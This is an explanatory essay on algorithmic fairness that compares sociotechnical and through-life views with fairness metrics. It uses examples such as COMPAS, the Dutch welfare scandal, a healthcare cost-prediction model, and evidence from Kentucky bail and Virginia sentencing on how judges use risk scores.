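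In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. One might still object to using the tool to jail people for crimes they have not committed, or to relying on a score that a defendant can hardly understand or challenge. These objections concern what the state owes every defendant, and equal false positive rates do not resolve them.

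Narayanan's main real-world example is the Netherlands, where officials in the 2010s used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. The resulting scandal led the prime minister and cabinet to resign. Such systems often rely on flawed data and give the accused no opportunity to appeal. Equalizing the Dutch system's error rates would have spread the false accusations more evenly without giving anyone a way to contest them.

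Some employers ask job candidates to record answers to a video system or to play a game in which they decide how long to wait before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan thinks such tools demean candidates even if they show no disparity by race or sex, because people's opportunities come to depend on doing whatever a machine scores highly. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, it gave the same recording much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

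In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add an argument from procedural justice, which requires a decision-maker to treat like cases alike. They argue that in a society with structural injustice, an algorithm used alone distinguishes between cases too crudely to do this. For example, two loan applicants with the same short credit history might not be relevantly similar if banks had refused one of them credit because of race. They want designers to take account of such information and human decision-makers to deliberate about it. They therefore object to leaving the decision to the algorithm, and how much their remedy helps will depend on how well the humans deliberate.

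Auditors can measure some aspects of procedural fairness by counting how many people in each group appeal, how many succeed, and how long they wait. Procedural fairness therefore doesn't rule out statistics, but it requires data from outside the model. Auditors can't tell from these counts whether the reasons someone received were good ones. A person has to read the file to judge that.

### Assumptions on both sides

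Dolata and colleagues reviewed the literature on algorithmic fairness and found questionable assumptions among both engineers and social critics. The sociotechnical position does not simply side with the critics against the engineers.

Their abstract lists 310 articles, but the searches they report produced 166 and 114, for a total of 280. They also classify 210 articles as technical and 70 as social, which again adds up to 280, with three in four technical. The 310 is probably an error or a count from another stage of the work. The discrepancy hardly affects their argument, which depends on what the articles assume rather than on their exact number.

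They identify six assumptions in the technical work: engineering, equivalence, translation, distributiveness, explicitness and independence. Several of these overlap with the traps. Engineering assumes that unfairness is a fault engineers can repair, and translation assumes that a social understanding of fairness can become a formula without losing anything important. Distributiveness limits fairness to who gets what, leaving out procedure and treatment. The pretrial tool illustrates the other three. Its developer must assume that someone can list and record the relevant groups explicitly, that equal numbers are equivalent to equal treatment, and that the fairness of a score is independent of who reads it. Each of these assumptions is sometimes reasonable. However, a developer who cannot lawfully record ethnicity cannot make the groups explicit, and with the judges in the example above, a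 fair score did not produce a fair court.

Dolata and colleagues name three assumptions in the social critiques: the black box, the bad actor and purity. A critic who treats an algorithm as a black box may describe the harm well but cannot tell whether it came from the data, the prediction target or the threshold, and so cannot say what to change. A critic who looks for a bad actor may miss disparities that nobody intended, such as those due to infra-marginality. The criticism of purity applies to arguments that set human judgment against technology and imply that removing software makes a decision fairer, even though biased human decisions were one reason for introducing risk tools.

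They propose that fair outcomes depend on how technical and social structures influence each other. A sociotechnical analyst therefore has to examine the model's inner workings as well as the court. This also makes the position harder to dismiss as hostility to mathematics.

### Can a part be fair?

One reply to the category-error argument is that parts often have, in a derivative sense, a property that belongs mainly to the whole. Road safety depends on drivers, laws and weather, but we still call a set of brakes unsafe, and we know whose job it is to fix them. A model might be unfair in the same way.

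*On the Site of Predictive Justice* develops this reply into a principle. A model is predictively just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Lazar and Stone give the example of exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. They hold that such a fault is worse when it was avoidable, when it results from past injustice, and when a powerful organization backs the model. They consider infra-marginality an innocent cause that reduces the injustice.

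They give three reasons for keeping this judgment separate from judgments about decisions. Officials want to cite a prediction as the reason for a decision, and this would be circular if the prediction were acceptable only because of the decision it led to. Developers who ignored the distinction might adjust predictions to serve political ends. And engineers who built their own idea of a just society into a model could bypass the democratic process.

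*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that fairness belongs to the entire decision system because it concerns the effects of decisions on people's lives. In its view, a model's sole purpose is to inform the decision-maker. The modeler should report the risks as well as possible, and the decision-maker should choose a rule that fits a theory of distributive justice suited to the case.

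The reply succeeds against the strong reading of Selbst and colleagues. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after finding that it was biased by gender, and it would be odd to say that only the company's hiring system was biased and not the screener. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns, burden demographic groups unevenly and operate amid structural injustice, and still finds a moral difference between them. According to the paper, no existing theory, including Lazar and Stone's, fully explains that difference. If two tools used in such similar circumstances can differ morally, something about the tools themselves must matter.

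The moderate reading still holds, because an analyst cannot apply Lazar and Stone's principle by examining the model alone. The analyst also has to know which groups a society systematically disadvantages and why the model performs worse for them. Lazar and Stone criticize Hedden's coin example for leaving out background injustice and stakes, and suspect that the algorithm would look less fair if the example included them. They also accept that justice in outcomes and procedures matters more than justice in predictions. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether engineers owe people something specific that they cannot pass on to the court or company that uses the model.

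### Where does the system end?

If fairness belongs to the whole decision system, an analyst has to decide where that system ends. A pretrial system includes judges, but judges see only the people whom police arrest and prosecutors charge. Commanders decide where police patrol, legislatures pass the laws that police enforce, and decades of housing policy shaped the neighborhoods. An analyst can't trace every influence, but can be accused of falling into the framing trap for stopping early.

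Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything in the analysis would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask analysts to draw a boundary that includes "at least one technical element and one social element", such as a model and the judges who use it. They also ask analysts to state which parts they examined, so that nobody mistakes a claim about the model and the judges for a claim about the police.

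This is a sensible minimum, but it gives little guidance on which social element to include. A vendor could satisfy it by studying how clerks enter data while ignoring the judges. They also recommend identifying the particular decision to which fairness applies, which is more useful here. If that decision is whether to detain someone, the boundary has to include the judge and anyone else who can change the result.

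An analysis that starts from one decision can miss wider injustices, as Narayanan's account of hiring shows. Employers mostly impose video games and automated interviews on applicants for jobs in shops and call centers, and rarely use them to hire psychologists or software engineers. People with lower incomes therefore bear most of the harm. This pattern appears only across the labor market, so no fairness metric for a single tool would reveal it, and neither would a study of the tool and one employer's recruiters. The right boundary for an analysis depends on the suspected injustice, so analysts who suspect different injustices can reasonably draw different boundaries around the same model.

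### What engineers can do

Engineers may also complain that the critique describes what is wrong but leaves them little to do. Selbst and colleagues partly admit this. They propose a process instead of the technical solution that a computer science paper would normally offer, and say it will require engineers to learn new skills or work with social scientists.

The process goes through the traps in reverse. Before building anything, the team asks whether a technical solution is appropriate, and then whether introducing it would change the problem it is meant to solve. Next it considers whether the tool can accommodate fair procedures and disagreement about what fairness means. It then checks the tool's assumptions against the setting where it will be used, and finally decides which people to include in the analysis. The team may stop the analysis at any point and start building, provided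 that it publishes what it found as limitations. From researchers far from any application, Selbst and colleagues would accept a clear statement of the contexts in which a result holds.

Much of this advice is practical, but engineers often lack the authority to act on it. A vendor's employee can run a pilot study or document a limitation but cannot decide that a county should release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, and the vendor loses a sale if the county does. The advice to consider not building a system is really addressed to governments and customers, who are better placed to follow it. Lazar and Stone's advice is compatible with these recommendations and gives engineers a more definite task, which is to test a model's performance for disadvantaged groups across the range of thresholds a decision-maker might reasonably choose, and to leave the choice to those with the authority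 to make it.

In *Algorithmic fairness as sociotechnical system*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2025) sort the information that passes between the social and technical sides of fairness work into seven categories, so that engineers and social scientists can tell each other what they need to know. The researchers, from the Dutch justice ministry's research center and a university of applied sciences, drew the typology from the literature, so its derivation does not show whether it improves any real system.

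### The position in 2026

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described researchers in fair machine learning as actively engaging with the critique only two years after Selbst and colleagues published it. It is less clear whether this has changed what those researchers do in practice.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by the distribution of results. Nineteen also included procedural fairness, which concerns how decisions are made, but only one listed interactional fairness among its measures. As remedies, 39 reviews covered techniques for adjusting a model, 13 discussed involving humans in the system's development or use, and four discussed making fairness part of the design process. Of the 25 humanities and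 social science papers, 23 treated fairness as a product of history, power and structural inequality, and seven argued that some technologies, such as surveillance systems, should not be built at all.

The contrast partly reflects how Valença and de Souza Santos chose the papers. One of their criteria for human sciences papers was that they critique engineers' approaches to fairness, so it is unsurprising that 20 of the 25 accused practitioners of neglecting social complexity. They also compared these individual papers with reviews from the engineers' side, and reviews tend to repeat standard definitions. Even so, the challenge those reviews mentioned most often was that fairness depends on context. Engineers seem to accept the diagnosis of Selbst and colleagues more readily than they change their methods.

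Valença and de Souza Santos illustrate the limits of metrics with Uber drivers in Rio de Janeiro, several of whom were killed after navigation software sent them through areas under militia control. No fairness metric would have caught this. But the example also shows a danger in the sociotechnical position, which is that "unfair" can come to cover every harm a technology causes. A route that endangers any driver who follows it is a safety failure. It becomes a fairness problem if, say, the company maps dangers more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

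Lindermayr and colleagues propose that a system is fair only if auditors can verify its formal properties at every step and the people subject to its decisions regard it as fair. They expect people to judge a system by their own understanding of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. Someone with time and motivation may study the available information, while someone under pressure may rely on a shortcut, such as whether they trust the institution. Two people could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system even if they agree on what fairness requires.

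The framework is at an early theoretical stage, with interviews and experiments still to come, but data alone will not solve the problem that people can be wrong about whether a system treats them fairly. A company might win their approval with friendly explanations of a biased model, or a false rumor might turn them against a good one. Lindermayr and colleagues respond that the aim is informed and well-calibrated judgments. But to know whether a judgment is well calibrated, we need some standard of fairness besides people's approval. Perceived fairness is therefore better evidence about legitimacy and trust than about whether a decision was just, although complaints from those affected can alert auditors to a problem that no one thought to measure.

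Narayanan, who describes co-writing a textbook on fairness and machine learning as disillusioning, now wants researchers to ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organizations that make decisions with the help of software. In this view, metrics are at best diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, and developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. Narayanan also credits public scrutiny of biased algorithms with some successes, including changes that British police made to a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighborhoods.

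## The through-life position: fairness has to be addressed at every stage

Advocates of the through-life approach want developers and users to identify, justify and recheck fairness at every stage of the AI lifecycle, from the first plan for a system to its retirement. A court could accept the sociotechnical argument and still fail to do this if it studied how its judges use risk scores, published a thorough report, bought the tool and never returned to the question.

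### Why a test at deployment comes late

Kaas and colleagues blame the habit of checking fairness only around deployment on a common argument that they think is wrong. According to this argument, a system can't treat people unfairly before it is used on them, so developers can leave fairness until they have finished building. The timing is also convenient because project teams tend to pause between development and deployment anyway.

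This reasoning confuses when a harm reaches people with when someone causes it. By the time a model is tested at deployment, its developers have already chosen a prediction target, gathered data and decided what the model will take into account. If the test shows a gap between groups, they are more likely to adjust the model than to start again. Kaas and colleagues call this treating "the symptoms rather than the root causes".

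*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, gives an example based on a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospital administrators wanted a model to identify the patients most in need of extra care. They had no direct record of need, so the model predicted it from the cost of each patient's past care. Less had been spent on minority patients than on equally ill patients from the majority, because some could not get time off work or transport to a clinic, and some distrusted doctors after past mistreatment. The model therefore gave minority patients lower scores, and they missed out on care.

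A test just before launch might have found nothing wrong. Calibration compares scores with the recorded target, so a model that predicted costs equally well for both groups would have passed. If the developers had noticed that few minority patients qualified and lowered the threshold for them, more would have received care, but the model would still have ranked patients by cost. Minority patients with easy access to a doctor would have ranked above sicker ones without it. To fix that, the developers needed a different target, and it would have been easiest to choose one before training.

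Recent evidence mostly supports the diagnosis. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which reviews material published outside academic journals, found that fairness gets the most attention during or after model development and the least in early design and governance. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) observes that most metrics and corrections still apply to a model or a data set. The gray literature differs slightly from Kaas and colleagues' account, since it shows developers thinking about fairness while they build the model, not only when they launch it.

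### Twelve stages, twelve decisions

Kaas and colleagues divide the lifecycle into three phases (project design, model development and system deployment), each with four stages. They wanted an intermediate level of detail. Some lifecycle models cover only the machine learning and leave out planning and user training, while others cover almost everything, including the history of the society around the system.

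The table gives one decision and one possible harm for each stage. The decisions are adapted from questions in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, a report from the same project, and most of the harms are adapted from Leslie and colleagues and from Kaas and colleagues.

| Stage | A fairness decision | A possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| *Project design* | | |
| 1. Project planning | Whom to include in the team | Nobody points out that a health app will exclude people without smartphones |
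| 2. Problem formulation | What the model should predict | A model that predicts cost passes over patients in need |
| 3. Data extraction or procurement | Which records to use | Health records leave out people who rarely see a doctor |
| 4. Data analysis | How to treat gaps and biases in the data | Teenagers who fear punishment skip questions about drugs, and the model learns only from those who answer |
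| *Model development* | | |
| 5. Preprocessing and feature engineering | Which categories to keep | A screening program overlooks eligible transgender patients |
| 6. Model selection and training | Which kind of model to choose | The most accurate model overall is the worst one for a small group |
| 7. Model testing and validation | Which groups and measures to compare | A comparison by ethnicity hides errors that depend on skin tone |
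| 8. Model documentation | What to explain, and to whom | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the system rated them high risk |
| *System deployment* | | |
| 9. System implementation | How to fit the system into existing work | Staff have to reorganize their work around a tool that nobody asked them about |
| 10. User training | What role the user should play | Doctors abandon correct diagnoses because the system disagrees |
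| 11. System use and monitoring | Who watches for problems | The system gets worse for one group and nobody notices |
| 12. Updating or deprovisioning (taking the system out of service) | Who can change or withdraw the system, and when | A faulty system stays in use because nobody has the authority to stop it |

Many of these choices don't look like fairness decisions when a team makes them. In the screening example, a public health program is meant to invite everyone eligible for a cervical cancer test. Its developers select patients aged 25 to 64 who are recorded as female, so the program will never invite a transgender man who has a cervix but is recorded as male. The database has no field for sex recorded at birth, so nobody could find this mistake by comparing error rates between the groups in the data.

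Most of the workbook's cases are illustrations and do not describe particular projects. They show how an early choice can cause harm, but a team can't use them to work out which of the twelve stages causes the most harm.

### Tracing a gap to its source

The stages matter partly because the same gap between groups can need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two invented projects. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the data contain too few women, and the model improves when she adds more. A colleague builds a model to predict which job applicants will make good lab technicians, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants. The model rarely recommends women, and it still rarely does so after he adds data on more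 women.

Suresh and Guttag write the process as a chain of functions, which makes the difference clear. X stands for people's real characteristics and Y for the real outcome. A sampling function s determines which people enter the data. Measurement functions r and t turn X and Y into the records X′ and Y′. Training produces a function f that predicts Y′ from X′. An evaluation function k measures how well f performs, and a decision function h turns a prediction and whatever else the decision-maker knows into a decision. Seven sources of harm arise along this chain.

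| Source | What goes wrong | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reproduce an unjust world | Language models learn to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men | X, Y |
| Representation bias | The data include too few people of some kind | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the US and 1% from China | s |
| Measurement bias | The records distort reality, often more for one group | Diagnoses stand in for illness, though doctors miss some conditions more often in certain groups | r, t |
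| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same data mean different things | Software reads a local rapper's lyrics in Chicago teenagers' tweets as threats | f |
| Learning bias | The training method sacrifices accuracy on rarer cases | Developers shrink a model, and it keeps mainly what it learned about common cases | f |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks | k and its data |
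| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | Judges use a prediction of reoffending to set the length of a sentence | h |

Collecting more data changes s but not t. That helped with heart attacks, where the fault lay in s. In the hiring project, the fault lay in t, the step that turned real suitability into a rating, so the project needed better ratings. Suppose the raters recognized 90% of suitable men but only 60% of suitable women. Another 10,000 women's records from the same raters would contain the same error, and the model would learn it more reliably. Historical bias is in X and Y themselves, so even perfect measurement would preserve it. Developers may be able to reduce it by deliberately sampling some cases more than others.

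Suresh and Guttag decline to give a checklist of remedies because they don't want to suggest that a complete one exists. Their chain is most useful to someone who has found a gap and wants to know its cause. The twelve stages are more useful to a team that has not built anything yet, because the chain starts with data collection and has no step for deciding whom to consult or what the system is for. Kaas and colleagues exaggerate when they write that "essentially nothing" is said about timing, since Suresh and Guttag had already organized their whole account by stage.

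### The lifecycle as a loop

Leslie and colleagues use a wider model with four parts:

- The world is the society that exists before the project, including its patterns of discrimination.
- Data are the records that people and institutions in that society produce. If some patients avoid hospitals because of past mistreatment, for example, hospital records will say little about them.
- Design covers the whole project, from planning to deployment. All twelve stages in the first table fit inside it.
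- The ecosystem consists of the laws, markets, funding and institutions that influence which systems get built and who benefits from them.

The four parts form a loop because the ecosystem and the systems it produces change the world that the next data come from. Kaas et al. and Suresh and Guttag also describe the lifecycle as a loop.

The simpler reason is that developers return to earlier stages. They may revisit the data after a poor test result, or how the system fits into a clinic after complaints during user training. Kaas and colleagues add that a major update should reopen the planning stage, including the question of whether the system is a good idea at all.

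Fairness also has to be addressed at every stage because a system's decisions can affect the data it later learns from, which creates a feedback loop. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories where managers judge workers by recorded errors. Suppose workers at two sites each make 100 errors a month, and inspectors catch half of them at the first site and a tenth at the second. A model trained on the resulting records, 50 errors and 10, rates the first site five times worse. Managers then send that site more inspectors, and the next month's records make it look worse still. The gap grows even though nobody has changed the model, and a test against the recorded errors would confirm its predictions.

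The world can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Leslie and colleagues mention models for children's social care whose data span several years, during which the law may have changed the threshold for intervening. Two identical families could then have different recorded outcomes because social workers assessed them in different years. A model trained on old records may also fit the present population badly, even in the place where the data came from.

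If the lifecycle is a loop, no fairness assessment can be final, because today's system affects the conditions in which people will collect the next system's data. An assessment of today's system can at best cover those conditions.

### Scope and timing are separate choices

An assessment can be narrow or wide in scope, and either kind can happen once or continue for the life of the system.

| | At one moment | Through life |
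|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the model's outputs | *A parity test before launch* detects gaps between the chosen groups in the test data. It misses how people use the outputs and anything that changes later. | *Continuous monitoring of the same metric* detects gaps that open during use. It misses whatever the metric leaves out, such as a bad prediction target. |
| Wide: also the people and institutions around the model | *A one-off social impact assessment* detects foreseeable problems with the system's purpose, its users and access to it. It misses effects that nobody predicted and those that develop with use. | *The combined approach* can also detect slow changes in how people use the system, and trace them to earlier decisions. It misses problems that nobody reports or thinks to look for. |

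A case from Leslie and colleagues shows why one dimension can't replace the other. Developers build a tool to help general practitioners diagnose 20 common skin conditions and decide whom to refer to a specialist. They train it on 30,000 cases and make sure it performs equally well across ethnic groups. When hospitals pilot it, clinicians report that it often misdiagnoses patients with dark skin. The developers look again and find that it works better for Black patients with lighter skin than for those with darker skin.

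The test before launch missed this because it averaged results within each ethnic group. Suppose the tool catches 90% of high-risk cases in every group. If half of the Black patients with high-risk conditions have lighter skin, and the tool catches 98% of their cases, then it catches only 82% of cases among those with darker skin.

Monitoring the same metric for ten years would not have helped, since the figure could have been 90% every year. Monitoring is good at detecting change. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) recommends periodic revalidation and automated alerts when performance drifts for a subgroup. Such alerts might show that the tool had become worse for older patients after clinics bought new cameras, but they would miss a fault that had been there from the start and was hidden by the choice of groups.

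A one-off impact assessment might have caught the fault, if someone had asked dermatologists or dark-skinned patients what could go wrong. But it would also have had to predict how doctors would behave. If they checked the tool's advice carefully in the first year and then got out of the habit, the assessment would no longer match how the clinic used the tool.

In the pilot, the fault was found because clinicians could report problems that the metric did not cover and were still being asked after the launch test. The developers then collected more images of darker skin and changed the metric to compare skin types. This case does not count against measurement, because the developers learned what to measure from a wider inquiry.

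In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider how an AI system might affect people with protected characteristics before they adopt it, and to monitor its effects during and after implementation. The duty also applies to contractors that develop or use AI to deliver a public function. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which wrote the part of the workbook on this duty, tells these organizations to draw on complaints and the views of service users as well as data, and to consider stopping if they find unforeseen harm.

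The two dimensions are not completely independent in practice. During planning and problem formulation there is no model yet, so there are no outputs to compare. Someone who looks only at outputs can assess fairness from the time developers have a trained model until they retire it, but not earlier. Assessing fairness at every stage therefore requires widening the scope at least a little.

### The people who work with the system

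A table of errors covers only the people the system scored, while a through-life approach also covers others, such as the nurses who enter the data and the doctors who receive the predictions. Kaas and colleagues cite a list of at least eight groups with a stake in an AI system, including regulators, accident investigators and insurers. They argue that researchers usually consider only one of these groups, and that when researchers do mention doctors, it is generally because doctors might treat patients unfairly.

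Unfairness can affect doctors too. Doctors who weren't consulted during design may have to fit an awkward tool into their working day, and those who aren't trained will have to teach themselves to use it. The most serious problem is unclear responsibility. A doctor needs to know whether to treat a prediction like the opinion of a junior colleague or a senior one, and what will happen if they reject it and turn out to be wrong. Kaas and colleagues fear that the doctor becomes a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The doctor may also be held legally liable, becoming a "liability sink".

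Notes from the project's *Fairness and Health Equity Workshop (York)* describe how this happens with a self-driving car. The software warns the safety driver too late, so the driver brakes too late, and people blame the driver because software has no moral agency. The notes cite a US crash involving Uber in which the legal blame fell on the driver, not the company.

Monitoring raises the same problem. Hospitals may expect doctors to watch for faults simply because they are closest to the system. Kaas and colleagues think this could be fair if the hospital paid the doctors for it or gave them fewer other duties. Otherwise it adds to their work, and it can harm patients if a doctor spends the consultation examining the software. Doctors may also be badly placed to monitor the system because each sees only some of the patients, so they could all miss a decline in its overall performance.

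A doctor who takes most of the blame for a system but controls little of it has an ordinary complaint about fairness, because an institution has distributed burdens badly. It is reasonable to ask whether this is just bad management, since no protected group has to be worse off and no fairness metric would detect the problem. Kaas and colleagues describe these burdens as risks and do not measure how often they occur.

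### Cost, responsibility and hindsight

Examining a system at twelve stages takes more resources than running one test. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that teams often neglect the wider questions because they lack money or skills. LOTI's *LDW Datathinks*, a post from a body that works with London's local councils on technology, notes that developers often have to explain to the rest of their team why assurance is worth the resources. A small charity that buys a scheduling tool can't study it as thoroughly as a hospital should study a diagnostic system.

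The approach doesn't require equal effort at every stage or for every system. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests that buyers ask the supplier which groups the training data covered, what bias the developers found and which fairness tests they ran. Early scrutiny may also save money, since changing a prediction target during planning is probably cheaper than changing it after a hospital has installed the model, but none of these works compares the costs.

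Another worry is that if everyone shares a duty at every stage, nobody will take responsibility for it. A wider model makes this worse. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* concedes that the circle of world, data, design and ecosystem makes it hard to say who is responsible for what. It raises the question of what a software engineer is supposed to do after learning about historical inequalities in access to healthcare.

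The report divides the project into stages because a stage is small enough to assign to someone. An engineer can't make hospitals accessible but can check whether the data omit people who rarely visit one. A named manager can decide when to withdraw the system. This works only if the people named have the authority to act, and it leaves out harms that result when several acceptable choices combine. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole project. A single test at launch has an advantage here because one person signs off on it.

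The objection from hindsight is harder to answer. Cost looks like an obviously bad measure of need after the harm has occurred, but a team at the planning stage faces hundreds of choices and can't know which one will matter. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), which shares the aim of treating root causes, supports this objection. It reports that without clear guidelines and tools, even machine learning specialists struggled to suggest how particular design choices would affect a model's behavior. It also found very few methods for applying a stage-by-stage approach. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) recommends repeated, mandatory fairness training for all staff, but training alone is unlikely to be enough if specialists find the task so difficult.

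Some harms can still be foreseen. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* describes an imaginary hospital that wants to predict flu outbreaks, partly from social media posts. A team prompted to consider its data sources could see in advance that the people who post most may not be the age group that flu affects most. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* draws on safety engineering to propose a more systematic way of foreseeing such harms. It treats a fairness problem as a hazard that can spread from one step of an organization's work to the next. The method was first tried with expert focus groups and has since undergone case studies in real organizations. These studies can show that people are able to use the method, but not that it prevents unfair decisions.

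The through-life approach relies on later stages to deal with harms that nobody foresaw earlier. If a team records why it chose a target or left out a category, and someone keeps monitoring the system, the team can trace a gap that appears in the third year to the choice that caused it. The medical researcher in Suresh and Guttag's example did not foresee that her model would miss heart attacks in women, but she found the gap before any patient depended on the model, guessed the cause and tested her guess. When a system is already in use, people are harmed before anyone discovers the mistake, which is a reason to start with a small pilot and make the system easy to withdraw.

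## Does a fair model lead to fair decisions?

Suppose a county uses a risk tool that is equally accurate for two groups of defendants, and the tool recommends release for 100 low-risk defendants in each group. Judges release 80 of those defendants in group A and 60 in group B. Their decisions create a 20-percentage-point gap in release rates that was not in the tool's recommendations.

The judges may be harsher on group B, but the same gap can appear even if every judge treats the two groups alike. Suppose the county has two courts. Judges in the first follow every recommendation, and judges in the second follow half of them, regardless of group. If 60 of group A's defendants go to the first court and 40 to the second, the judges release 60 + 20 = 80 of them. If 20 of group B's go to the first and 80 to the second, the judges release 20 + 40 = 60.

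Both cases are examples of the framing trap, but they are invented, so they show only that a model and the decisions made with it can differ in fairness. Economists have looked for such differences in two American states that gave judges risk scores but let the judges decide.

### Kentucky: one recommendation, many judges

Bail judges in Kentucky usually decide by telephone, within minutes. A court officer describes the case and reports the defendant's risk level, which comes from a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Scores run from 0 to 24, and the judge hears only whether the score is low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above).

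In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they serve as a comparison group. If judges became more lenient with everyone else but not with them, the law is the likely cause.

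Before the law, judges waived money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, and this may have caused some of the increase. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised leniency by between 4.6 and 6.2 points for defendants near the cut-off, where the usual rate was 16%.

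Another result suggests that the judges were responding to something other than information. Defendants who faced a misdemeanor charge and had no risk factors were obviously low risk, so the label added little to what a judge already knew. Judges still became about 15 points more lenient toward them. Albright attributes this to political cover. As McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistake is visible only when the judge is lenient, since nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Once the legislature recommends release, it shares the blame if something goes wrong.

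The 2024 version reports that before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates, 30% and 31%. The law raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. White defendants were then more likely to receive lenient bail than Black defendants with exactly the same score. High-risk defendants, to whom the recommendation did not apply, showed no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

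Albright also calculated that if judges had always followed the rule, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap across all risk levels was 9.3 points. The scores could therefore account for roughly a third of the gap, and judges' discretion accounts for the rest.

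Most of that discretion resembles the two courts in the invented example. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants changed less, with a response about 4 points smaller for every 10-point increase in that share. Albright suggests that the law gave judges less political cover in racially mixed places. That is plausible but unproven, because the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural.

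Caution is also warranted because the data include less than three months from before the law, and the main text of the 2025 version leaves out the racial analysis. Albright also compares defendants with equal scores, who pose equal risks only if the score is calibrated within each racial group. But any fault in the checklist existed both before and after the law, so it cannot easily explain why a gap opened in June 2011.

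### Virginia: unequal use, but no clear change in the gap

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offenses. The state wanted to keep about a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the tool recommended an alternative, such as probation, for those with the lowest scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change for eligible and ineligible defendants. They also compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who had almost the same score but received different recommendations.

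Judges paid attention to the tool. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative sentence, and overall incarceration did not fall. Sentences became shorter for defendants with low scores and longer for those with high scores, and the two effects canceled out. The tool was supposed to make sentencing more lenient, but judges seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation for an alternative sentence as advice against one.

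The findings about race are harder to summarize, partly because different versions of the paper emphasize different results. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, although they could not rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. They also ran what they describe as an exploratory analysis of the judges who seemed to respond most to the tool. In those judges' courts, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', and their probability of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, though the second figure is only weakly significant.

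The abstract of one version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports that judges were more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white, but that the tool neither worsened nor reduced the state's racial disparities. The abstract of the published article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) does not mention race. It reports that the tool produced no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration, but that incarceration would have fallen if judges had strictly followed the recommendations.

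The online appendix to the published article (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) helps to reconcile these results. Stevenson and Doleac compare defendants who had the same risk score, judge and recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Black defendants received sentences roughly 13% longer than white defendants', even after adjusting for a second, more detailed prediction of risk. But they found no statistically significant change in the racial gap after the tool was introduced, whether they tested periods of two, six or seven years.

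Unequal treatment of defendants with the same score may predate a tool, so an evaluation needs data from before the tool was in use to show whether it made things worse. If judges gave Black defendants 13% longer sentences both before and after a tool was introduced, their decisions would be unfair, but the tool would have changed nothing. In Kentucky, by contrast, defendants with the same score had received similar treatment until the recommendation was introduced.

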